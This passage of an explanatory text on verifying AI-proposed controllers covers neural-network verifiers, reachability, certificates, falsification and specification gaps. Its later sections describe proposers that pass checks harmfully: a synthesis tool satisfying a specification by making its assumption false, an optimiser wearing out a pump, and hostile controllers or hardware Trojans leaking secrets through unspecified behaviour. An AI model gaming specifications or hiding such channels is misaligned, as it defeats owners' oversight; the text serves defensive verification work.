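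The quickest method bounds each neuron separately. Here a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement because it combines a = 2, which occurs at x = 2, with b = 0, which occurs only when x is 1 or less.

A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line in x. Over this range, a ≤ (x + 2)/2 and b ≥ (x − 1)/2. Subtracting cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 3/2, which is tighter but still above 1.2.

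The verifier then splits the range at the point where the first neuron switches on. If x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0 and so does the network. If x ≥ 0, then a is exactly x. Since b is always at least x − 1, y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. In both cases y is below 1.2, which completes the proof. If the requirement were y ≤ 0.9, the verifier would search for an input that breaks it, such as x = 1, and running the network on that input would confirm the violation.

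Each neuron that can be either on or off within the input range may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2^300 cases. This is another form of state explosion. Verifiers remain practical because good linear bounds settle most cases long before the verifier has to split every neuron into on and off.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

The best-known test of these methods comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large lookup table. Each has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft, and scores five possible turn advisories. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks, such as whether a network avoids advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead. Their solver extended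 the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and considered a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when simpler repairs kept failing. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

Those first checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, each within a 116-second limit. The property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47. Graphics processors account for part of the improvement. However, these properties concern single advisories, and researchers have since found failures when the networks run in a closed loop.

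In the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It works much like the valve example, using line bounds with optimised slopes and splitting where the bounds are too loose. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some allowed only one of 150,528 pixels to vary. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it settled only 123 of 200 problems. The organisers of that test had removed the easiest problems, which biases the comparison slightly against the smaller networks. Still, the range of inputs, the type of network and how it was trained clearly matter at least as much as its size.

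For an owner who wants to accept a controller on a proof, the competition's error counts matter as much as its scores. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the tool NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, against one from α,β-CROWN. False proofs are harder to catch than false alarms, because a tool that reports a violation must supply an input, which the organisers check by running the network on it. Tools supply nothing to check with a reported proof, so an error is found only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers already know the answer. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but the organisers had filtered out most problems with known violations, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have done equally well.

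Researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, but an owner who relied on its verdicts alone would be adding AI-written software to the trusted base.

A better arrangement is for the verifier to produce a proof that a simpler program can check. In the valve example, the proof would record where to split the range and which inequalities to add in each case, and the checker would need little more than arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built an independent checker of this kind for proofs from the network verifier Marabou. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. (Many verifiers also assume exact real numbers, while controllers compute with rounded ones, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification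 at the Software Level* (2025) warns that existing techniques cannot certify the software itself.)

### Following the closed loop

A proof about a network's outputs doesn't by itself show that the plant is safe. The valve network may never command more than 1.2 and still let the pressure rise too high. Reachability analysis addresses this by computing a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach. It starts from the set of possible initial states, bounds the controller's outputs over that set, works out which states the plant could be in after one control period, and repeats from those states.

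Schilling notes in *To safe AI control systems in three steps* that for nonlinear plants no algorithm can always decide whether the system reaches its goal while avoiding error states. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain all the reachable states but which may contain others. If this set avoids the error states, so does the system, but if it includes any of them, the result is inconclusive.

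The surplus can grow at every step because each calculation has to include the surplus from the step before. Suppose a plant adds the controller's output u to its state x, and the controller outputs u = −0.5x. Each step then halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, after ten steps it is within about 0.001 of zero. A crude tool would bound u between −0.5 and 0.5, ignore that u depends on x, and add the two ranges. This would give a range for x of −1.5 to 1.5 after one step, and about −58 to 58 after ten.

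Splitting the starting range into 100 pieces cuts the error after ten steps from 58 to about 0.6, but doing the same in four dimensions would take 100 million pieces. Better tools avoid much of this error by tracking how the output depends on the state, using polynomials or similar descriptions instead of plain ranges.

The annual ARCH competition has a category for closed loops with neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 test systems with between 2 and 12 state variables, to which researchers applied four tools. One of them, CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, proved the requirement in 14 of 23 cases, found a violation in seven and reached no verdict in two. Some of its results were:

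| System | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | Time covered | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 neurons | 10 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | No verdict after 95 s |

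The docking failure is the most informative because the plant has only four state variables and linear equations, and its simulations look stable. Sasaki and colleagues nevertheless report that the computed set "explodes over time". The quadrotor has three times as many variables and was verified, but only for 5 seconds of flight with the starting angles fixed at zero. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart only after its developers shrank the starting range to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, so the proof covers less than 3% of the original volume.

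The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but CORA verified the robust one about 180 times faster. That controller was trained on whole sets of states instead of individual points. A proposer can therefore do a great deal to make verification practical. An owner can encourage this by setting a time limit for the check and rejecting any controller that can't be verified within it.

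### Certificates that hold for all time

Reachability analysis covers a fixed period, but many controllers run indefinitely. A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time without computing any trajectories. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced the idea in 2004. It uses a function B that assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
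- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B is also ≤ 0 at the next state, whatever disturbance the environment assumption allows.

Safety follows by induction. The first condition guarantees that every run starts with B ≤ 0, and the third guarantees that if B ≤ 0 at one step, then B ≤ 0 at the next. The second condition requires B > 0 in every unsafe state, so no run ever reaches one. For plants that change continuously, a common version of the third condition requires B to be falling wherever it equals 0.

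The halving plant shows how an untrusted AI system can supply the function. Suppose the next state is now 0.5x + d, where the disturbance d can take any value from −0.2 to 0.2 at each step. The plant starts within 0.1 of zero, and states at a distance of 1 or more from zero are unsafe. The AI system might first suggest B(x) = x² − 0.01, which is at most 0 exactly on the starting region. A solver searches for a state and a disturbance that violate one of the conditions. It finds x = 0.1 and d = 0.2, which lead to 0.25, where B is positive.

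The proposer might then suggest B(x) = x² − 0.25, which is at most 0 when x is within 0.5 of zero. From any such state, the next state is at most 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 from zero, so the third condition holds. The starting and unsafe states also fall on the correct sides. The solver finds no counterexample, and the proof holds for any number of steps. The crude reachability tool would have expanded this plant's range without limit.

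A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state. It must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step until the system arrives. The tank's distance from level 5 played a similar role, shrinking at each step until the tank refilled. Without disturbances, V(x) = x² works for the halving plant, because its next value is x²/4. Under mild conditions, such as a continuous system and a bounded region, this decrease means the state gets arbitrarily close to the target and stays there. Engineers can therefore use a Lyapunov function to prove a liveness requirement for a real-valued plant.

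For most nonlinear plants, no general method produces either kind of function. In *Global Lyapunov Functions* (2024), Alberto Alfarano, François Charton and Amaury Hayat trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to suggest Lyapunov functions. They made training examples by choosing a function first and then constructing a system for which it works. The model outperformed existing algorithms on polynomial systems and found new functions for some systems that those algorithms can't handle. Its answers are formulas, so a checker can test the conditions directly.

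The certificate can also be a neural network, in which case a network verifier checks it. Ladner and colleagues include two such tests. The first uses a neural controller and a learned Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The tools had to determine whether the function's conditions held in each of 80 ring-shaped regions, with less than half a minute per region on average. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, finding that the conditions held in 68 and failed in 12. No other tool settled more than nine. The second test uses learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 problems, finding that the conditions held in six and failed in six.

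These results show that verifiers can confirm good learned certificates and reject bad ones, at least for small systems. They don't show how often learning produces a good one, because the tests' designers chose the mix of good and bad certificates. The networks are also tiny. The drone's has 275 parameters, including a small network trained to imitate the drone's equations, which the designers used in place of the equations to make checking easier. The resulting proof is therefore about the imitation, and applying it to the drone would need a further proof that bounds the difference between the two.

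### What is left when no proof arrives

If a verifier runs out of time, the owner can't tell whether the controller is faulty or just hard to verify. Falsification searches for a simulated run that breaks the specification. Schilling places it before verification so that engineers fix the faults that are easy to find before putting effort into a proof.

Falsifiers usually search for the lowest robustness score, since a negative score means a violation. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The search can set the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three. With full throttle at only the first three moments, the car reaches a top speed of 119.6 within the period and narrowly meets the requirement, with a score of about 0.4.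 Full throttle at all seven gives a top speed of 120.2 and a score of about −0.2, which is a counterexample.

Conventional falsifiers treat this as a search over ten unlabelled numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, in work from September 2026, gave the task to the language model GPT-5 mini and explained what the numbers meant. After each simulation, the model also received the car's speed over time and the moment that determined the score. In all ten runs, its first attempt made the car break the speed limit, which random sampling never achieved in ten runs. Across 21 specifications for five simulated systems, the model matched or beat the best tools from the 2025 ARCH competition on 14, and on six of these it needed only one simulation every time.

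The language model can miss violations that other methods find, so a search that finds none is weak evidence that a system meets its specification. On four specifications, the language model found no violation in ten runs of up to 100 simulations each, while a competing tool, FReaK, found one in every run. For the specification on the car's gear changes, FReaK needed an average of 2.4 simulations. On a test with a neural controller, the language model found a violation in one run out of ten, while random sampling, which had a larger budget, found one in all ten. A counterexample proves that the simulated system violates its specification, but a failed search does not give the probability that a fault remains.

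Random sampling can put an upper bound on how often a controller fails. If a controller fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N. After about 3,000 clean runs, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that p is below 1 in a billion would take about 3 billion clean runs. The calculation doesn't depend on the controller's size or how it works, so it applies to systems far too large to verify.

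The number of clean runs needed depends on how many controllers the proposer submits. To keep the overall chance of wrongly accepting one at 5% across 100 submissions, the owner would need about 7,600 clean runs per controller, with fresh random conditions every time.

Some verification tools use a related method, conformal prediction, on networks too large for their exact techniques. In the simplest version, an engineer runs the system 999 times under randomly drawn conditions and records the lowest robustness score. If the next run's conditions are drawn the same way, it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring lower. This figure is an average over possible sets of 999 runs, so the chance can be higher after an unlucky set.

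These figures apply only to runs drawn in the same way as the sample. A heatwave that changes how customers use water would invalidate them, and so would an attacker who chooses the worst conditions. They also cover only the length of the runs, so even a billion clean runs of 1,000 steps would miss the faulty tank controller's later failure.

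## What if the specification leaves something out?

The tank controller passed every check, but it would soon wear out the pump. When customers draw 1 unit at every step, the level runs 5, 4, 5, 4, and the pump is off at 5 and on at 4. The pump therefore starts or stops at every step, and if a step is one minute, it starts 720 times a day. The proof is valid despite this flaw because the owner's two requirements concern only the level.

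The usual remedy, also used in domestic thermostats, is to switch on at one level and off at a higher one. Suppose a new controller turns the pump on at 3 or below, turns it off at 7 or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. While the pump is off, the level falls by at most 1 per step, so it can't skip past 3. At 3 the pump comes on and raises the level to 4 or 5. The pump can run only at level 6 or below, and one step from there raises the level to 8 at most. The level therefore stays between 3 and 8. Under steady demand, the pump now starts once every eight steps, or 180 times a day.

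The new controller breaks the refill requirement. If the level falls to 4 with the pump off and customers then stop drawing from the tank, it stays at 4 forever. The owner could keep the requirement and move the thresholds to 4 and 8, which would hold the level between 4 and 9. Or the owner could accept a tank resting at 4 and change the requirement to G (x ≤ 3 → F x ≥ 5), which the new controller meets within two steps. Either way, fixing one gap means proving all the requirements again.

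The owner also has to write down the pump requirement, or the next proposer may bring the defect back. With p for "the pump is on", one version is G ((p ∧ X ¬p) → G[1,4] ¬p), which means whenever the pump stops, it stays off for at least four steps. The new controller satisfies this because the level needs at least four steps to fall from 7 to 3. The old controller fails because it keeps the pump off for only one step.

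An experienced engineer would probably have separated the two thresholds without being told to. Written requirements for hand-built machinery can omit such details because designers supply them from habit. An AI proposer may have learned the same habits, but a proof of the written requirements does not assure the owner of this.

### What the ACAS Xu properties left out

The specification for the ACAS Xu networks has a much more serious gap of this kind. The benchmark properties concern single advisories, but the system is meant to prevent collisions, which requires G ¬(ρ < 500 ∧ τ = 0), where ρ is the horizontal distance in feet and τ is the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Whether this property holds depends on how the aircraft move under a long series of advisories. Bak and Tran tried to prove it in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*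 (2022), but found collisions instead.

The method works backwards from collisions. It divides all the possible collision states into about 1.27 million small sets, by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are closing vertically. For each set, it computes exactly which states could have led there one second earlier under a given advisory. It keeps only those in which the networks would have issued that advisory, then repeats this for the second before that. If no earlier states remain, the collisions in that set can't happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a route from a normal start to a collision.

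Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that there were finitely many possible inputs, then ran the networks on each one to see what they advised. This works for a network of any size or type, provided it has few input variables. Because rounding changes the system, they replayed each collision on the original networks and used a finer grid if the collision no longer occurred.

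The search usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but can't get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of an intruder behind it, and the system turns it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the system switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, at the moment when the intruder's relative angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input is the cause. With rounding, they proved the system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and also at one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for that aircraft and 185 for the intruder. These proofs don't cover the original networks.

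These networks were an early prototype, but the analysis favoured them by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory at once and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Random simulation under the same conditions found few of the failures. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. In 150 million, no collision occurred with the aircraft following the advisories flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882.

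Engineers often judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of collisions with and without them. The encounter in which the system turns the aircraft back towards danger also shows a weakness in this method, because a system can prevent many collisions, cause a few new ones and still score well. We could instead require that the system never cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened, but checking this means comparing two flights, one with the system and one without. In general, LTL can't express that comparison, because an LTL formula is true or false of one execution at a time.

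### Requirements that demand nothing

A specification can also include a requirement that has no effect. Suppose the owner types "or" instead of "and" in the level requirement, which then becomes G (x ≥ 1 ∨ x ≤ 9). Every number is at least 1 or at most 9, so every controller passes. Before anyone designs a controller, a tool can catch this mistake by checking whether any behaviour violates the formula.

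Vacuous satisfaction is harder to notice when it depends on the design. Suppose the owner adds a low-water alarm with the requirement G (x ≤ 2 → alarm). Under the repaired controller the level never falls below 3, so the requirement holds even if nobody has connected the alarm. To detect this, a tool can replace "alarm" with "false", which makes the requirement as hard to satisfy as possible, and run the checker again. The new formula is equivalent to G (x > 2) and still holds, so the alarm contributed nothing to the proof. The owner still wants a working alarm for cases that the model excludes, such as a burst main. A useful check would drop the assumption that customers draw at most 1 unit and then verify the alarm alone.

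In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM gave an efficient test of this kind for a restricted set of formulas. They reported that in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. In *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (1999), Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the test to a much wider range of formulas. By their definition, a pass is vacuous if the tool could replace some part of the formula with anything and the formula would still hold. If that part occurs only once, the tool need only try replacing it with "true" and "false".

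This definition also raises false alarms. In the original refill requirement, G (x ≤ 4 → F x ≥ 5), the tool can replace "x ≤ 4" with "true" and get G F (x ≥ 5), which the first tank controller also satisfies. So the definition labels the pass vacuous, although the tank does fall to 4 and refill. The condition is merely redundant, because any level above 4 is already 5 or more. Ben-David and Kupferman (2013), in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, note that users value many vacuity warnings highly and find others meaningless, and they propose ranking the warnings by importance.

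Specifications that a program infers from recorded behaviour can be empty for a different reason. If all the recordings are of good behaviour, the shortest formula that fits them is "true", as Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*. One remedy they describe is to set a maximum length and look for a formula that fits the recordings when no stricter formula within that length does. But a strict formula can require something that the recorded system merely happened to do. Recordings of the first tank controller would support G (x ≤ 6), and the better controller would then fail the specification.

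If a specification's assumptions contradict each other, every controller passes. For example, if one clause assumes that customers draw at most 1 unit and another assumes they draw at least 2, no behaviour meets both assumptions, so the requirements never apply. This mistake is unsafe, unlike contradictory requirements, which no controller can meet.

### Controllers that break the assumption

Even consistent assumptions can be a weak point if the controller can influence whether they hold. Designers usually need assumptions. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a car that must follow another car and keep it in view. If a third car may move freely, it can block both the view and the road within two steps, so no controller can guarantee success. A GR(1) specification therefore has the form A → G, where A describes how the environment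 must behave and G describes what the controller guarantees. This formula is true whenever A is false.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example in which a synthesis tool satisfies a specification by making its assumption false. Two robots share a maze of six cells, and each has to go through the same middle passage to reach its targets. The specification for the first robot is (G F a₁ ∧ G F a₂) → (G F b₁ ∧ G F b₂), which means that if the other robot keeps visiting its two targets, the first must keep visiting its own two. The tool, slugs, produced a controller that makes the first robot wait until the other has gone up, then move onto the other's lower target and stay there forever. The other robot can't complete its rounds, so the assumption is false and the specification holds, even though the first robot never reaches its upper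 target. A sensible controller would make the first robot wait for the other to clear the passage and then go through.

The tank would have the same problem if the controller also operated the outlet valve. The controller could then satisfy any requirement of the form "if customers keep drawing water, then ..." by shutting the valve.

Majumdar and colleagues fix this by also requiring that, whatever has happened so far, the environment still has some way to fulfil its part. Their algorithm finds controllers that meet this condition, and its running time grows at the same rate as that of ordinary GR(1) synthesis. Adding another LTL requirement can't achieve the same effect, because LTL formulas are evaluated on one execution at a time, and a single execution doesn't show which alternatives remain open. CTL can express the condition as AG EF a₁ ∧ AG EF a₂, which means that from every state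 the closed loop can reach, some continuation reaches a₁ and some continuation reaches a₂. A CTL checker can therefore test whether a finished controller supplied by an AI system meets the condition.

The condition is still fairly weak because the other robot only needs to have a way through, however long or awkward. A stricter approach is to require the controller to bring about both A and G, but often no controller can. For the car, Li and colleagues instead use a controller that monitors for situations that could lead to a failure and alerts the driver a fixed number of steps before a failure can occur.

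### Would a changed design still pass?

The owner could have found a hint of the pump problem by making small changes to the design and rechecking it. *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) studies checks of this sort. In the basic version, a tool takes a design that satisfies its specification, reverses one signal in one state and runs the model checker again. The specification covers that state for that signal if it now fails. Otherwise, it did not depend on the signal's value there.

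For the first tank controller and the owner's original requirements, the results are:

| Level | Pump setting | Effect of reversing it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | on | Tank can stay at 4 forever, so the refill requirement fails | Yes |
| 5 | off | Level stays between 5 and 7, so both requirements hold | No |
| 6 | off | Level stays between 4 and 8, so both requirements hold | No |

The requirements allowed either choice in two of the controller's three decisions, so they leave the timing of the pump mostly open. An owner can't learn from this alone that pumps wear out, but one who looked into why the timing was open might well think of wear.

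Removing a behaviour from a design, such as one branch of an "if" statement, cannot make it fail an LTL requirement that it met before, because LTL requirements apply to all behaviours and the reduced design has fewer of them. In a later paper, *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (2003), Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi therefore use a different test for such changes, checking whether the reduced design passes only vacuously. In their example, a circuit must satisfy G (grant1 → F grant2), meaning that every grant1 is eventually followed by grant2. Without the state that issues grant1, the requirement holds only because grant1 never occurs, which shows that the original requirement concerned that state.

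Another approach starts from the proof. *Specification quality metrics based on mutation and inductive incremental model checking* (Todorov, Taha and Boulanger, 2020) discusses tools that find a minimal set of model elements sufficient to prove a property and trace them to lines of code. Lines not used in any proof are either redundant or unconstrained by the specification. This helps less with a neural network, because a reader can't interpret a list of unused weights. For designs that nobody can read, it makes more sense to reverse the controller's outputs in particular plant states, as in the tank table, because the results are about levels and pumps.

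The repaired tank controller achieves complete coverage on the same test. It has nine reachable combinations of level and pump setting, and with the revised refill requirement and the four-step rest, reversing the pump decision in any of them violates a requirement. Running the pump at 8 takes the level to 10, and leaving it off at 3 can strand the tank there. Each of the other seven changes can cut a rest short. The specification is still incomplete, though. If electricity costs three times as much in the early evening, the owner would want the pump to run at other times where possible. The model has no clock and no prices, so no change to the design could have revealed the omission.

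No coverage test can solve this problem. If two owners have the same tank, controller and formulas, but only one pays a flat rate for electricity, the specification may be complete for that owner and incomplete for the other. A test that receives only the design and the formulas returns the same answer for both, so it would then be wrong about one of them. Chockler and colleagues argue that, in practice, completeness depends entirely on the competence of whoever writes the specification. They also warn that the designer has probably overlooked any behaviour missing from the specification, since the same person often designs the system and writes its specification.

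A stricter test could flag everything the specification permits but the design doesn't do. Chockler and colleagues reject an earlier method of this kind because a design passes it only if the specification is essentially as detailed as the design. Such a test would be self-defeating for an unreadable controller, because the owner would need a specification as complicated as the controller itself.

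### Careless, optimising and hostile proposers

How much an omission matters depends partly on how the proposer picks among the controllers that pass. Suppose one in 100 of these is harmful in a way the specification doesn't cover. A careless proposer, whose mistakes are unrelated to the omission, submits a harmful one about 1% of the time. If the owner adds requirements that reduce the share to one in 1,000, the risk falls by a factor of ten. A hostile proposer that can find the harmful controllers submits one every time, before and after the change. Extra requirements stop it only if they exclude all the harmful controllers or leave so few that it can't find any.

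An optimising proposer can do as much damage with no ill intent, as the tank example shows. Suppose the owner asks for the controller with the largest safety margin on the level requirement, measured by its worst robustness score. The first controller keeps the level between 4 and 6, so its worst score is 3. The repaired one lets the level range from 3 to 8, so its worst score is 1. Any controller that scores 3 must behave like the first one, because it has to keep the level between 4 and 6. The pump must therefore be on at 4, in case customers draw water, and off at 5 and 6, in case they don't. A careless designer might choose this controller by accident, but an optimiser seeking the widest margin is certain to choose it, and so wear out the pump, unless the specification includes wear.

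The best evidence about hostile proposers comes from chip design, where companies often buy parts of a chip as source code from outside suppliers. A supplier can hide malicious logic, called a hardware Trojan, in that code. Fern and Cheng (2015), in *Detecting hardware Trojans in unspecified functionality using mutation testing*, point out that existing detection methods assumed a Trojan breaks the specification under some rare condition. They describe Trojans that leak secrets without breaking the specification, because the Trojans change only behavior that it leaves open. Such a Trojan doesn't need a rare trigger to avoid detection. Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, add that nobody can fully specify a complex modern design, and that existing verification methods can't detect these Trojans.

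The specification for a simple adder might be G (ready → out = a + b), which puts no condition on the output while "ready" is off. A malicious supplier could send a secret key along the output wires at those moments, and the proof would still hold. The tank's original requirements also allow the pump to be either on or off at levels 5 to 7, so a hostile controller could use the pump to send one bit per step to anyone who can hear the motor.

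Fern and Cheng use mutation because it can help find what the specification leaves out. Where a change to the design goes undetected, a Trojan could hide too. Reviewers would then have to decide which undetected changes matter, and a large design may have a great many. In 2017, Fern described a second step, guaranteeing that the unspecified parts contain no Trojan without first specifying how they should behave. For the adder, the owner could leave the idle output's value unspecified and require only that it not depend on the key.

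### Is a narrow safety property enough?

That suggests the owner may not need a full description of good behaviour, only a guarantee against a few serious harms. Chip buyers have tried this with proof-carrying hardware, which applies Necula's scheme for untrusted code to circuit designs. In *Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property* (2012), Love, Jin and Makris proposed that buyer and supplier agree on security properties that set the limits of trusted operation without specifying exactly what the circuit does.

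Bidmeshki and Makris (2016), in *Steps Toward Automated Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property (PCHIP) Framework*, give an example of a security property for a processor, which is that each instruction may access only the memory locations specified in its own fields. This blocks hidden leaks through memory and leaves the supplier free to implement the instructions however it likes. For encryption circuits, their tool labels each signal by how secret it is and tries to prove that no secret reaches an output without passing through an approved operation, such as encryption. The proof succeeded for a genuine circuit for AES, a standard cipher, and failed for versions with deliberately inserted Trojans. It also failed for a circuit for DES, an older cipher, because of an accidental design flaw that could leak secrets.

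The ACAS Xu case also supports the reply. The requirement that mattered was a single line about distance, and it didn't have to describe good flying. The problem was that researchers mostly proved properties of single advisories, which were easier to check. Necula's safety policy was also short, and it ended by forbidding the code to touch anything else in the table. A rule that forbids everything except a short list of actions covers harms its author never thought of, and the processor property works the same way.

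A narrow property excludes only the harm it describes. An encryption circuit that always outputs zeros leaks nothing, so it would pass a check for secrecy alone, but it would fail its first ordinary test. A circuit that works perfectly until a certain date and then shuts down also leaks nothing, and ordinary tests would miss it. Tests can therefore catch a fault the specification omits if it shows in normal use, but if the fault is hidden, both the tests and the proof will miss it.

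Narrow properties also take work to write. Bidmeshki and Makris report that these properties are usually specific to one design, so buyers can't reuse them. In *IP Trust Validation Using Proof-Carrying Hardware*, Guo, Dutta and Jin (2017) acknowledge that the approach has had trouble scaling to large designs.

A list of permitted actions is weakest when the harm comes from a pattern of actions. The tank's pump has only two settings, and the owner has to permit both, so the list can't rule out the frequent starts that wear the pump out. To prevent this, someone has to know that frequent starts are harmful and write a formula, with the right operators and intervals, that forbids them.

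## Can people tell what a temporal-logic specification permits?

When people accept a controller without reading it, someone has to read the formulas and work out what they permit together. For the tank, that person would have had to notice that the two original requirements allow the pump to start every other minute.

Researchers often describe temporal-logic specifications as interpretable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Only three cited any social science in support, and none had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

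### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults. Each participant judged 30 situations in a capture-the-flag game on a grid, where the blue team had to avoid the red players, reach a flag and carry it home. The red players never moved. Each situation came with an STL specification for blue's plans, and the participant chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
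- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because some plan meets it and still loses.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%.

Participants leaned towards calling specifications valid. More often than not, they gave this answer both for valid specifications and for ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly accepting a specification is the dangerous kind of mistake for an owner about to install a controller, and a second reviewer with the same bias could easily repeat it.

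The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English text with words in place of the symbols, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English text, but format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't explain most of the errors. Length did not significantly affect accuracy either, although even the longest specification had only 49 symbols.

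Ratings are weak evidence of understanding, because people can prefer a format without understanding it better. *SpecSyn* (2026) reports that 17 graduate students rated AI-written specifications of program functions about as highly as the reference versions, but it did not test their understanding. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter test for specifications in two formal languages, one of which is Lean, where a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Readers would answer comprehension questions, including some that the specification doesn't settle. One specification would contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from their expectations instead of the text. In November 2026 this test was still a draft protocol.

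Siu's participants tended to score higher if they were more familiar with formal methods, but the rank correlation was only 0.28. The 13 who rated themselves familiar were very confident, but no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. An organisation therefore can't rely on an expert's confidence to decide which reviews to trust.

The experiment had only thirteen experts, and the game was new to all of them. They lacked the advantage of an engineer who has run a pumping station for ten years and knows which behaviours to worry about. The stakes were also low, at 67 cents per correct answer plus a bonus for the top score. Professionals might well do better on their own systems, but the claim that they can read specifications reliably still needs to be tested.

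### Why one trace is easier than all of them

A reader can check one trace against a formula by going through it step by step and seeing whether each obligation is met, which takes patience but little imagination. Siu's participants instead had to judge every plan that a specification allowed. If a player can stay put or move in four directions, there are 5^30 sequences of 30 moves, or nearly 10^21. Nobody can check that many one at a time, so the reader has to find a general argument that covers them all or think of one that goes wrong.

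Surveys of LTL users show a similar difference on a smaller scale. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, set three kinds of task, and the share of wrong answers rose from one to the next in every group. Three of their groups were:

| Group | Judging one trace | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
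| UK students on a course that uses temporal logic, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Researchers linked to a temporal-logic symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US students on an embedded-systems course | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The researchers included world-class specialists, though some were hurrying to finish during the conference. The first two groups also had to deal with finite traces, where it is less obvious what "next" means in the last state.

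*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same people, began after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience spotted it. The study surveyed students and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. The researchers were wrong 15% of the time when describing formulas in English and 28% of the time when writing formulas.

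The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always" (G). For the tank, this would turn the refill requirement, G (x ≤ 4 → F x ≥ 5), into x ≤ 4 → F x ≥ 5. Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step, when the level is 5, so every controller passes.

Several respondents made a less obvious mistake when specifying that a red light is on in exactly one state. They wrote F (red ∧ X G ¬red), which means that at some point the light is on and then stays off forever. A light that flashes fifty times before going off for good also satisfies this formula. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also requires the light to be off in every state before that point.

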